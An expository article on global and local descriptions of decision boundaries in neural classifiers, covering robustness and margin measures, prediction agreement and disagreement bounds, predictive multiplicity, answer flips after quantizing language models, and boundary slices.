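# Global and Local Decision Boundaries in Neural Classifiers, and How Each Is Measured

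## Decision boundaries and the two ways of describing them

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. The labels divide the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where those regions meet. Nobody can draw this boundary for a network that classifies photographs, because the input space has too many dimensions. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the boundary lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

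Researchers describe a decision boundary indirectly, in two ways. A global description covers how the classifier separates the classes across the data as a whole, while a local description covers what happens to the label when one particular input changes slightly. The two descriptions can differ greatly for the same network. For example, some networks label most of their test images correctly, yet every one of those images can be altered, too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that changes the label.

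### Scores, regions and boundaries

A neural classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit as the label. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, write this as a function from an input to C real numbers, where C is the number of classes, followed by the choice of the largest. Many networks then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label or the boundary.

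The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that receive its label. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the pairwise boundary between neighbouring classes i and j as the inputs where their scores are equal, fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). Because this is a single equation, the boundary normally has one dimension fewer than the input space. It is a curve when the inputs are points in a plane, and a 3,071-dimensional surface for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions.

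With three or more classes, the equation needs the condition that no third class scores higher than the two that tie. Suppose a photograph scores 2 for cat, 2 for dog and 5 for horse. Cat and dog tie, but the label is horse, and a slight change to the photograph doesn't change it. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) uses this condition, and *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) uses it for language models. The full decision boundary is the union of all the pairwise boundaries.

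Lee and colleagues define the same set using only the labels. An input lies on the boundary between i and j if it has one of those labels and there are inputs arbitrarily close to it with the other. This definition also works for a classifier that outputs only labels. It can differ from the score-based definition in unusual cases involving ties, such as when two scores touch without crossing.

In a two-dimensional example, Panahi and colleagues consider two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points with the same spread, and show that the boundary of the best possible classifier is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two centres. If the centres are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. About 2.3% of each cloud falls on the wrong side, so even the best classifier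 is right only 97.7% of the time. At a distance r to the right of the line, the probability of the right-hand class is 1/(1 + e^(−4r)), which is 0.5 on the line, 0.60 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.98 at a distance of 1.

### Measurements around one input

A perturbation is a change made to an input, either at random or by an adversary looking for an error. A norm is a rule for measuring the size, or length, of a perturbation. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single element. Both belong to the ℓₚ family, in which the length of a perturbation δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

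The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is larger. In a CIFAR-10 image with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, or about 0.03, produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ length of 0.03 and an ℓ₂ length of 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 produces one with a length of 1 under both norms. The second change is about 32 times as large as the first under ℓ∞, but smaller under ℓ₂. Neither norm is well suited to blanking out pixels or words, which alters few elements but may alter each of them completely. The usual measure for such changes is the masking ratio, the fraction of elements blanked out.

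The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label, under a stated norm. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) lists "input margin", "minimum distortion" and "robust radius" as other names for it. In the plane, the point (1, 0.5) has a boundary distance of 1, and the shortest path across the boundary is straight left. Moving the point any distance up or down doesn't change its label.

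The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, and it shrinks to zero at the boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes this margin, which is a difference between network outputs, from boundary distance, which is a length in input space. In the plane example, the classifier can produce a single score, positive for the right-hand class and negative for the left, whose size serves as the margin. Panahi and colleagues prove that two common training objectives lead to the same boundary here but to different scores. Cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the true class, gives a score of 4r. Squared error against targets of −1 and +1 gives tanh(2r), which levels off. Moving a point from distance 1 to distance 2 therefore doubles the first score from 4 to 8 but raises the second only from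 0.96 to 0.999.

For a linear classifier, the logit margin fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) converts exactly to a distance. The distance from x to the boundary between classes i and j is (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weight vectors of the two classes and the norm is the dual of the one used for distance (ℓ₂ pairs with itself, ℓ∞ with ℓ₁). A deep network is linear only in its last layer, so the formula gives a distance in the network's internal feature space, not in its input space. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether inputs with small logit margins are close to the boundary. In networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, Ngnawé and colleagues found rank correlations of up to 0.86 between logit margin and estimated boundary distance, though two of their CIFAR-10 models showed a weaker correlation.

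*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier as ε-locally-robust at an input if it makes the same prediction for every input within distance ε. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the same definition. A classifier is locally robust at an input for any ε smaller than the input's distance to the decision boundary, so at the point (1, 0.5) it is locally robust for any radius below 1. The definition does not involve the true label, so a network that labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, and keeps that label under every small change, is locally robust there. Robust accuracy counts only the inputs that keep the *correct* label.

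### One boundary, two descriptions

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) give working definitions of the global and local descriptions. Their method for testing explanations of classifiers involves further training on randomly masked inputs, so they had to check whether that training disturbed the boundary. They define the "global decision boundary" as the overall separation between classes in the input space, which reflects how well the classifier tells classes apart on a broad scale, and the "local decision boundary" as how the model responds to small perturbations around individual data points. To check the global boundary, they compared accuracy on clean inputs before and after the extra training and measured how often the two models' predictions agreed. To check the local boundary, they tracked accuracy and agreement while masking more and more of each test input.

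Both definitions get their meaning from the measurements attached to them, since neither specifies a set or a number. This is a reasonable approach, but a network has only one boundary, and the wording can suggest separate global and local ones. The labels of all possible inputs would determine the whole boundary and the network's response to every perturbation of every input. The two descriptions differ because each measurement captures only a small part of that information.

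In the two-cloud example, we can draw 1,000 test points, including (1, 0.5). If we keep the vertical line but extend a thin spike of the left-hand region across it, passing between the test points and stopping 0.05 short of (1, 0.5), no test point changes its label. Clean accuracy is unchanged, and agreement with the straight-line classifier is 100%. Yet the distance from (1, 0.5) to the boundary has dropped from 1 to 0.05, and adding a spike beside every test point would shrink all their distances in the same way.

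With the spikes removed and the whole line shifted to x₁ = 0.3, agreement with the original classifier across the two clouds falls to 98.3% and accuracy falls to 97.2%. The average distance to the boundary hardly changes, because most points on the right are 0.3 closer to it and most points on the left are 0.3 farther away.

The spikes illustrate the argument and are not meant to describe real networks. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found the boundary close to CIFAR-10 test images in many directions at once, which is evidence against sharp, isolated protrusions. But real networks do show a gap between the two kinds of measurement. In the same study, the training method affected boundary distance and curvature much more strongly than architecture or test accuracy did, and Lee and colleagues warn that two models with similar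 accuracy can have boundaries of substantially different shape.

### Three meanings of "global"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "global", which has at least three uses.

The first description, used by Zheng and colleagues, is global class separation, which means broad separation of the classes over the data. It depends on an evaluation distribution, which is the set of inputs to average over and the weight given to each. Parts of the input space that contain no data have no weight.

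The second use refers to the complete boundary as a set. Lee and colleagues use "global decision boundary" to mean the union of all the pairwise boundaries, including the parts that run through noise images no camera would record. Researchers can only sample or summarise this set. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) compares a network with a copy that stores its weights at lower precision. It labels a grid of points on chosen two-dimensional slices and measures how much the boundary cells of the two versions overlap. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measure the boundary's surface area using small local volumes.

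The third use concerns a property that must hold at every possible input. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that a draft ISO standard uses "global robustness" in this sense, but that the field has no agreed definition. No classifier that uses more than one label can meet the obvious definition, local robustness at every input, because a small push will always change the label of inputs right next to the boundary. Leino and colleagues get round this by letting the classifier decline to answer in a strip between regions. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) exempts inputs whose logit margin falls below a threshold. With either approach, proof takes a lot of computation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that earlier global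 verifiers were limited to tens of neurons, compared with thousands for local ones.

A boundary among inputs that look like static does not affect global class separation. It is still part of the complete boundary, and if the network is confident near it, the network is not globally robust.

Robustness averaged over a test set is a summary of local behaviour, because each term in the average describes the model's behaviour around a single input. Ngnawé and colleagues call this average a global property of the model, which is right in the sense that it gives one figure for the whole model. The last column of the table treats it as a summary of local behaviour.

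| Measurement | Question | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | What share of unaltered test inputs gets the correct label? | Global class separation |
| Prediction agreement | On what share of inputs do two models give the same label? | Global class separation on unaltered inputs; local behaviour on perturbed ones |
| Boundary sampling and slices | Where does the boundary run, and has it moved? | The boundary as a set |
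| Decision boundary volume | How much surface does the boundary have? | The boundary as a set |
| Boundary distance | How small a change to this input alters its label? | Local behaviour |
| Logit margin | How far ahead is the top-scoring class? | Local behaviour, in units of score |
| Local robustness | Does the label hold everywhere within a given radius of this input? | Local behaviour |
| Robust accuracy | What share of inputs keeps the correct label under every perturbation up to a stated size? | Local behaviour, averaged |
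| Accuracy curve | How quickly does accuracy fall as perturbations grow? | Local behaviour, averaged |
| Global robustness | Does the label hold around every possible input, apart from the exempted ones? | A property of the entire input space |

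## Clean accuracy and prediction agreement

For N unaltered test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, the clean accuracy of a classifier f is the share it labels correctly, (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], where the bracketed term is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The error rate, e, is one minus the accuracy. Accuracy therefore measures only how often test inputs fall inside the region f assigns to their true class.

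A confusion matrix keeps more of the information. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell holds a count of test inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 300 photographs, 100 each of cats, dogs and horses:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Dog | 16 | 82 | 2 |
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 98 |

The diagonal contains 260 of the 300 labels, so the accuracy is 86.7%. Of the 40 errors, 34 are cats labelled as dogs or dogs labelled as cats. The boundary between the cat and dog regions evidently cuts through the data of both classes, while the horse region contains nearly all the horses and very few other animals. A classifier with its 40 errors spread evenly over the six off-diagonal cells would have the same accuracy, but its errors would not be concentrated between cats and dogs.

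Accuracy also weights each class by its frequency in the test set, which can hide a complete failure to separate the classes. If 950 of 1,000 medical scans show healthy tissue, a program that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate, even though it has a single decision region and no boundary. The confusion matrix shows this failure because the column for predicted disease contains only zeros.

### Equal accuracy, different boundaries

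Different boundaries can have the same accuracy and the same confusion matrix. In the two-cloud example, the best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. Tilting it about the origin by 30 degrees to the left or to the right gives two lines that each classify 95.8% of points correctly and, by symmetry, have the same expected confusion matrix. But the two lines give different labels to 6.4% of the points, all in the wedges between them.

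Networks trained on photographs differ in the same way. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained one architecture five times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every run was about 76% accurate, but the predicted label and its probability for a given photograph could vary greatly between runs. A measure of how two such networks differ must therefore compare their predictions on each input.

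### Disagreement and its bounds

Disagreement is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different labels, D = (1/N) Σ 1[f₁(xᵢ) ≠ f₂(xᵢ)], and prediction agreement is 1 − D. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists "churn" and "jitter" among the other names for disagreement. The formula doesn't use true labels, so researchers can compute disagreement on unlabeled data.

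The two error rates, e₁ and e₂, limit how large or small the disagreement D can be. Let a be the share of inputs that only the first model gets wrong, b the share that only the second gets wrong, and c the share that both get wrong. Then e₁ = a + c and e₂ = b + c. The models always disagree when exactly one is wrong and never disagree when both are right. When both are wrong, they may choose the same label or different ones. D therefore lies between a + b and a + b + c.

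The difference between the error rates is e₁ − e₂ = a − b, and a + b can't be smaller than the size of that difference. The sum of the error rates is e₁ + e₂ = a + b + 2c, which is at least a + b + c. Putting these together gives

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ D ≤ e₁ + e₂,

with the further condition that D can't exceed 1.

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, illustrate how much disagreement can vary with one classifier that is 90% accurate and another that is 91% accurate. If the second is right wherever the first is right, corrects the first on another 1% of inputs, and repeats its wrong labels on the remaining 9%, the two disagree on 1% of inputs. If they never err on the same input, the first alone is wrong on 10% and the second alone is wrong on 9%, so they disagree on 19% of inputs even though their accuracy differs by only one point.

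The lower bound also makes agreement a more demanding comparison than accuracy. Two models that agree on 99% of the test inputs can differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point, whereas two models with equal accuracy can disagree on a share of inputs as large as twice their error rate. High agreement doesn't require high accuracy, since two copies of a bad model agree everywhere. For models that predict a number instead of a label, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that several standard training methods can lead independently trained models to similar predictions even when both remain inaccurate.

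### Agreement by chance

Two classifiers that both use the same label very often will often agree even if their choices are unrelated. Suppose two models each label 50 of the 1,000 scans as diseased, with only 20 scans in common. The models disagree on 60 scans, so their agreement is 94%, but both flagged only a quarter of the 80 scans that at least one flagged.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists developed for comparing human raters, corrects for label frequencies. It first computes the agreement expected from two independent models that use each label as often as the real ones do. This is pₑ = Σ s_c t_c, where s_c and t_c are the shares of inputs to which the two models give label c. For the scans, pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is then the observed agreement in excess of this figure, divided by the largest possible excess:

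κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. If both models had instead split the scans evenly between the two labels, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

Other corrections adjust for accuracy. Fort and colleagues divide disagreement by the error rate of one of the models, because accurate models have less room to disagree. Klabunde and colleagues call this error-corrected disagreement and note that it isn't symmetric, because the result depends on which model's error rate is the denominator. They also describe a min-max version, which gives the position of D between its smallest and largest possible values. The corrections can give very different values for the same pair of models. The table uses the 90% and 91%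 classifiers, with an assumed disagreement of 8% and ten labels that both models use equally often.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | D | 0.08 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.92 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) | 0.91 |
| Error-corrected disagreement, using the first model's error | 0.08/0.10 | 0.80 |
| Min-max-normalized disagreement | (0.08 − 0.01)/(0.19 − 0.01) | 0.39 |

The error-corrected figure shows that the two models disagree almost as often as the first one is wrong, even though a kappa of 0.91 suggests that they are nearly identical. Kappa is high because its estimate of chance agreement doesn't account for both models having learned to predict the same true labels. Two accurate models will agree on most inputs because both are right.

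A more informative baseline for accurate classifiers assumes that each model's errors fall on inputs at random. For this pair, exactly one model would be wrong on 17.2% of inputs. Both would be wrong on another 0.9%, usually with different labels, so the expected disagreement is about 18%. An observed disagreement of 8% means that the models share many of their errors, so their boundaries put many of the same inputs on the wrong side.

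### Why disagreement is often close to the error rate

The 8% in this example is realistic. Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeatedly trained a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10 and found an average accuracy of 91.7% and an average disagreement of 8.0%. The bounds allow disagreement anywhere from about 0 to 16.7%, but the measured value almost equals the error rate of 8.3%.

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that the rate at which two models disagree on test data is close to their test error when the models are trained on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this roughly holds across several image datasets and architectures even when both networks train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training examples. They had expected such networks to make much the same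 predictions.

One experiment used 100 networks for each source of randomness, trained with 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Networks that differed in both training data and starting weights had an average test error of 33.6% and an average disagreement of 34.8%. The figures were 33.7% and 30.7% when only the starting weights differed, and 33.5% and 30.2% when only the order of the training data differed. Test error and disagreement are close enough that one can estimate a network's error from unlabelled data by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree on that data.

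The explanation involves calibration. If a network is trained many times with different random seeds, the share of trained networks that choose a class can be treated as the probability the collection assigns to that class. The collection is calibrated if these probabilities match the true frequencies. For example, among inputs that 80% of the networks classify as cats, 80% are cats.

The proof is short for two classes. Suppose a share q of the networks chooses class 0 on a group of inputs, and the rest choose class 1. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an input with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). By calibration, a share q of these inputs belongs to class 0, and a random network errs on those with probability 1 − q. It errs on the remaining inputs with probability q, so its overall error rate is also 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.8, both rates are 0.32. Because the rates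 are equal for every value of q, they are equal over the whole dataset. If the collection is calibrated, the true label in effect behaves like the prediction of one more randomly chosen network.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between average disagreement and average error can't exceed a measure of miscalibration summed over all classes. The equality applies only to averages, and disagreement is larger than error on many individual inputs and smaller on many others.

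Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reply that the theorem is less useful than it appears. They show that the equality follows almost directly from the calibration condition, so the theorem adds little to that condition, and checking the condition on a new dataset requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid needing. They also find that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, which is when an error estimate would be most useful.

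The original experiments contain some failures of this sort. Jiang and colleagues tested networks across four image styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately for most combinations of training and test style. It failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

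The equality also depends on how much the training runs differ. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed both the starting weights and the order of the data, disagreement dropped to zero on CPUs, because every run produced the same network. On GPUs, whose arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable, it was 3.7%. The error rate stayed at about 8% in both cases. So it is reasonable to expect the rule to hold for separately trained networks on familiar data, but it doesn't predict how often a network will disagree with a modified copy of itself, such as a compressed or fine-tuned version.

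Where the rule holds, it indicates how much two boundaries have in common. With two classes and equal error rates, D = 2e − 2c, so D = e implies c = e/2. Each network then shares half of its errors with the other, and the rest depend on the random seed.

### Equally accurate models and individual inputs

An average disagreement of 8% could mean that every input has a small chance of changing its label, or that a few inputs change labels constantly while the rest never do. The difference matters when, for example, each input is a patient's scan. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform about equally well on a task, and predictive multiplicity refers to conflicting predictions within that set. Two measures of multiplicity are ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set disagree, and discrepancy, the largest disagreement rate between any two models in the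 set.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured multiplicity in medical imaging. They trained 50 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, 1,500 in all, using five datasets (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal OCT scans and chest X-rays). Networks in the same combination differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

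For each image, the researchers computed the chance that two randomly chosen networks give the same diagnosis. If n_c of M networks choose class c, this chance is Σ n_c(n_c − 1)/(M(M − 1)). With 45 of 50 networks choosing "benign" and 5 choosing "malignant", the chance is 0.82. They rescaled the result so that 1 means all networks agree and 0 means they disagree as much as possible, and counted an image as unstable if it scored below 1.

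The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with the ConvNeXt architecture, to 50%, for breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2. An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks differs from the rest, although only 4% of the possible pairs then disagree. This share measures ambiguity and tends to rise with the number of networks, so it isn't comparable to a pairwise disagreement such as the 8% for CIFAR-10.

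The networks may also not have been equally accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues compared confidence intervals for accuracy and found that only two networks in their main experiments were distinguishable from the best one in their group. But the breast ultrasound test set has only 156 images, so accuracies several points apart can be statistically indistinguishable.

They also ran McNemar's test, which is more sensitive because it compares the number of inputs that only one model got wrong with the number that only the other got wrong (a and b in the notation above). By that test, only 12.2% of the other ConvNeXt networks for CT scans were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Using the best of 50 as the reference will exaggerate the gap somewhat. Even so, the instability is better established than the claim that the models are equally valid.

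Instability was concentrated in particular images. Images that most networks classified correctly also had high agreement, but every network gave some images, especially X-rays, the same wrong diagnosis. Measuring agreement can't detect these errors, because all the networks' boundaries are wrong in the same place.

Larger networks reduced instability only where they also improved accuracy. On breast ultrasound, replacing EfficientNetB0 with the larger B4 raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and increased the share of stable images by 12.8 points. On X-rays, accuracy and the share of stable images barely changed, but 5.2% of the images switched between stable and unstable.

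There is some evidence that inputs on which near-equivalent models disagree are also at risk of changing label when a model is updated. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that these inputs often include most of those whose predicted labels change after retraining on new data. A developer could therefore train several versions before release and compare their predictions to learn which ones a later update is likely to change.

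### Answers that flip after compression

Compression gives a cleaner comparison than retraining because it starts from one finished model and alters it slightly. The most common method, quantization, stores a network's weights with fewer bits. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which act as classifiers when they pick an answer to a multiple-choice question or the next token (a word or part of a word) from their vocabulary.

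In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit language models with compressed versions. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes flips. Flips correspond to a + b and are a lower bound on disagreement, because they exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would have raised the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%.

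The two kinds of flip nearly cancel, even though a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of making it right, while any change to a right answer makes it wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the best and second-best options. The gap is smaller on average when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily.

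In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, compression changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Suppose a model with these rates starts at 65% accuracy, and half of its changed wrong answers become right. Then 3.3% of all answers go from right to wrong and 2.3% go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by about one point, although 5.6% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

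*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same cancellation in public evaluation records. It covers 1,707 comparisons, each between an original and a compressed model on one task, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, and the median share of flips was 12.0%. The two models had exactly equal accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression made 34 correct answers incorrect and 34 incorrect answers correct.

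These records contain only what people chose to publish, so they aren't a representative sample of compression methods. The newer models, all from a single vendor, had a median flip rate of 4.8%, compared with 13.7% for the older community-made models. In both groups, though, the flip rate was about five times the accuracy change.

Flips also determine how precisely a test can measure a difference in accuracy. The measured difference is a − b. When the true difference is zero, its variance is about (a + b)/N, which depends on how many answers flipped and not on how difficult the test is. Singh calculates that, at the median flip rate of 12%, a test needs 1,855 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate models are within 2 points of each other.

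In a controlled experiment, Singh compared two 4-bit versions of the same model, quantized with GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the problems flipped between versions, which raises the required sample to 2,730 problems. Changing the sample of text used to tune the compression reversed which method scored higher.

The number of changed predictions depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary and how far compression moves the scores. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted how often the top-ranked next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. For small perturbations, the share of changed choices is roughly half the average size of the shift in the logit margin, multiplied by the density of margins near zero. The formula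 includes the factor of one half because only a shift towards the boundary can change the choice, and compression shifted margins in either direction about equally often. For example, if the density is 0.2 per unit of margin and the average shift is 0.1, about 1% of the choices change.

Felicio also found that the share of changed choices can be predicted from the total variation between the models' probability distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. The median ratio between the two quantities was 1.05, so a total variation of 0.03 usually means that about 3% of the choices change. However, the ratio fell below one on computer code for two models in a follow-up test.

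In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images and quantized it to 4 bits. Only 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%) changed, but the scores behind the answers could still shift. Agreement records a change only when a score crosses the boundary, so two models can agree on an input while one is much closer to changing its label.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) starts from the finding that quantization mostly affects inputs on which the full model already had low confidence, and examines whether disagreement between two quantized copies can therefore reveal when a model is wrong.

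### Agreement depends on which inputs are tested

Every agreement figure is an average over an evaluation distribution, so changing the distribution can change the figure even if both boundaries stay the same. The two tilted lines from earlier disagree on 6.4% of points drawn from the clouds. They disagree on a third of points drawn uniformly from a disc centred on the origin, because the wedges between the lines take up 120 of the disc's 360 degrees. Most of the wedge area lies above and below the clouds, where there is little data.

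*Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into two measures. Distributional alignment is agreement on inputs drawn from the data, in practice a test set. Geometric alignment is agreement on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of the input features, so it estimates the fraction of the input space where two models give the same label. The two measures can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the data distribution and the uniform distribution.

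Santos and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a support vector machine and a small neural network are both 94% accurate but agree on only 45% of the input space. They attribute the equal accuracy to errors in different regions that balance out. By the disagreement bound, two models with 6% error each must agree on at least 88% of the test inputs, so almost all of their disagreement lies where the test set has few or no points.

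Two classifiers can also agree on most of the input space but differ in accuracy. In another example, a logistic regression and a decision tree agree on 95% of the space, but their accuracies differ by 12 points, so they must disagree on at least 12% of the test inputs. They disagree only in thin bands that contain a disproportionate share of the data.

To see how common such gaps are, Santos and colleagues compared pruned and unpruned decision trees on 92 datasets. The two kinds of alignment had a correlation of 0.75, and on several datasets the trees agreed on more than 80% of the test inputs but less than 30% of the input space. However, the pruning was severe. They used the strongest setting from a pruning sequence that ends in a single-node tree, which gives every input the same label. Many of the pruned trees may have been close to that, and on some datasets pruning reduced accuracy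 by more than 80 points. The experiment shows that large gaps can occur, but it is weak evidence about how often they occur between two well-trained neural networks.

For images, geometric alignment would have little to do with ordinary use, because an image with uniformly random pixel values looks like static. The right distribution depends on the question. Test data is appropriate for predicting whether users will notice a difference between two models, and a wider distribution for asking whether the models divide the input space in the same way. Some researchers instead compare models only on inputs near the boundary.

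A larger test set reduces sampling error, but the result still depends on the distribution the inputs are drawn from. If two classifiers agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn test inputs, their disagreement rate on further inputs from the same source is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from any other source. A boundary could also still lie very close to each test input, like the spikes in the two-cloud example.

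## Measuring the whole boundary away from the test inputs

Labels on test inputs don't determine where the boundary runs between those inputs. To locate it, researchers have to give the network other inputs, and the part of the boundary they find depends on which inputs they choose.

### Slices through three images

Any three images that don't lie on a single line determine a plane in input space. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) takes three CIFAR-10 training images x₁, x₂ and x₃ and uses a classifier to label a grid of points x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁) on the plane through them. Setting a = b = 0 gives the first image, and setting a = 0.5 and b = 0 gives an even blend of the first two. Colouring each point by its label gives a map of the decision regions around and between the three images.

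The map depends heavily on where the plane lies in the input space. When the researchers replaced the photographs with images of random pixels, the maps became almost uniform. DenseNet, for example, labelled all of these images as birds. Somepalli and colleagues also prove that a network whose output changes slowly enough must be nearly constant over most of the input space, but this condition is too strict to explain the maps. For images of this size, the theorem guarantees nothing if a perturbation of ℓ₂ length 0.2 can change a class probability by a half at even one point in the input space, and ordinary networks usually have many such perturbations.

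The researchers compare two networks by calculating the share of points on which the networks' maps agree, averaged over 500 planes with 2,500 points each. They call this score "intersection over union", but their formula divides by the total number of points, so it measures ordinary prediction agreement on blended images. The table converts their results for separately trained copies of the same network into disagreement rates. It also gives the highest possible disagreement rate between two copies on test images, which is twice the average test error.

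| Network | Test error | Largest possible disagreement on test images | Disagreement on slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 9.4% | 16.3% |
| VGG-19 | 6.9% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 18.0% | 35.9% | 33.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 24.5% | 49.0% | 24.9% |

Two copies of ResNet-18 or VGG-19 disagree more often on the slices than they possibly could on test images. Much of the difference between their boundaries therefore lies between the images, where a test set can't detect it.

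Different architectures also produce different maps. On a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently had an automobile region that the convolutional networks lacked. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test data despite having dramatically different boundaries. But they report accuracies of 95.3% and 75.5%, so the two networks' predictions must differ on at least 19.8% of test images.

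The maps also show how broken up the regions are. Somepalli and colleagues counted the separate regions on each of 1,000 planes for versions of ResNet-18 with different widths (the standard width is 64), trained on data in which 20% of the labels were deliberately wrong. The count peaked sharply at a width of about 10, where the network is only just large enough to fit most of its training data. Test error was also highest at that width, and separately trained copies agreed least.

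A slice covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions, and those two are not typical. In a small CIFAR-10 network, Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 directions in which the boundary is strongly curved and noise causes the most errors. The component of an adversarial perturbation in those directions had 64% of the perturbation's length, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two images. A plane built from such differences can therefore show a wide region of one label around an image even if the boundary is very close in another direction. A 50-by-50 grid can also miss any region narrower than the spacing between its points.

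### Boundary plots for language models

Sentences can't be blended like photographs, so plotting a language model's decision boundary requires a different method. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Nguyen and Grover prompt a model with labelled points from a two-dimensional problem and ask it to label new ones. The true boundary is a line, a circle or the gap between two crescents. Each point has only two coordinates, so a plot can show the whole boundary within the plotted range.

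However, each plot applies to only one prompt. The researchers also ran the open models (1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters) with 8-bit weights, and this compression can itself change labels near the boundary. *Decision Potential Surface* argues that such toy classification tasks don't extend to ordinary text generation, where every possible next token is a class.

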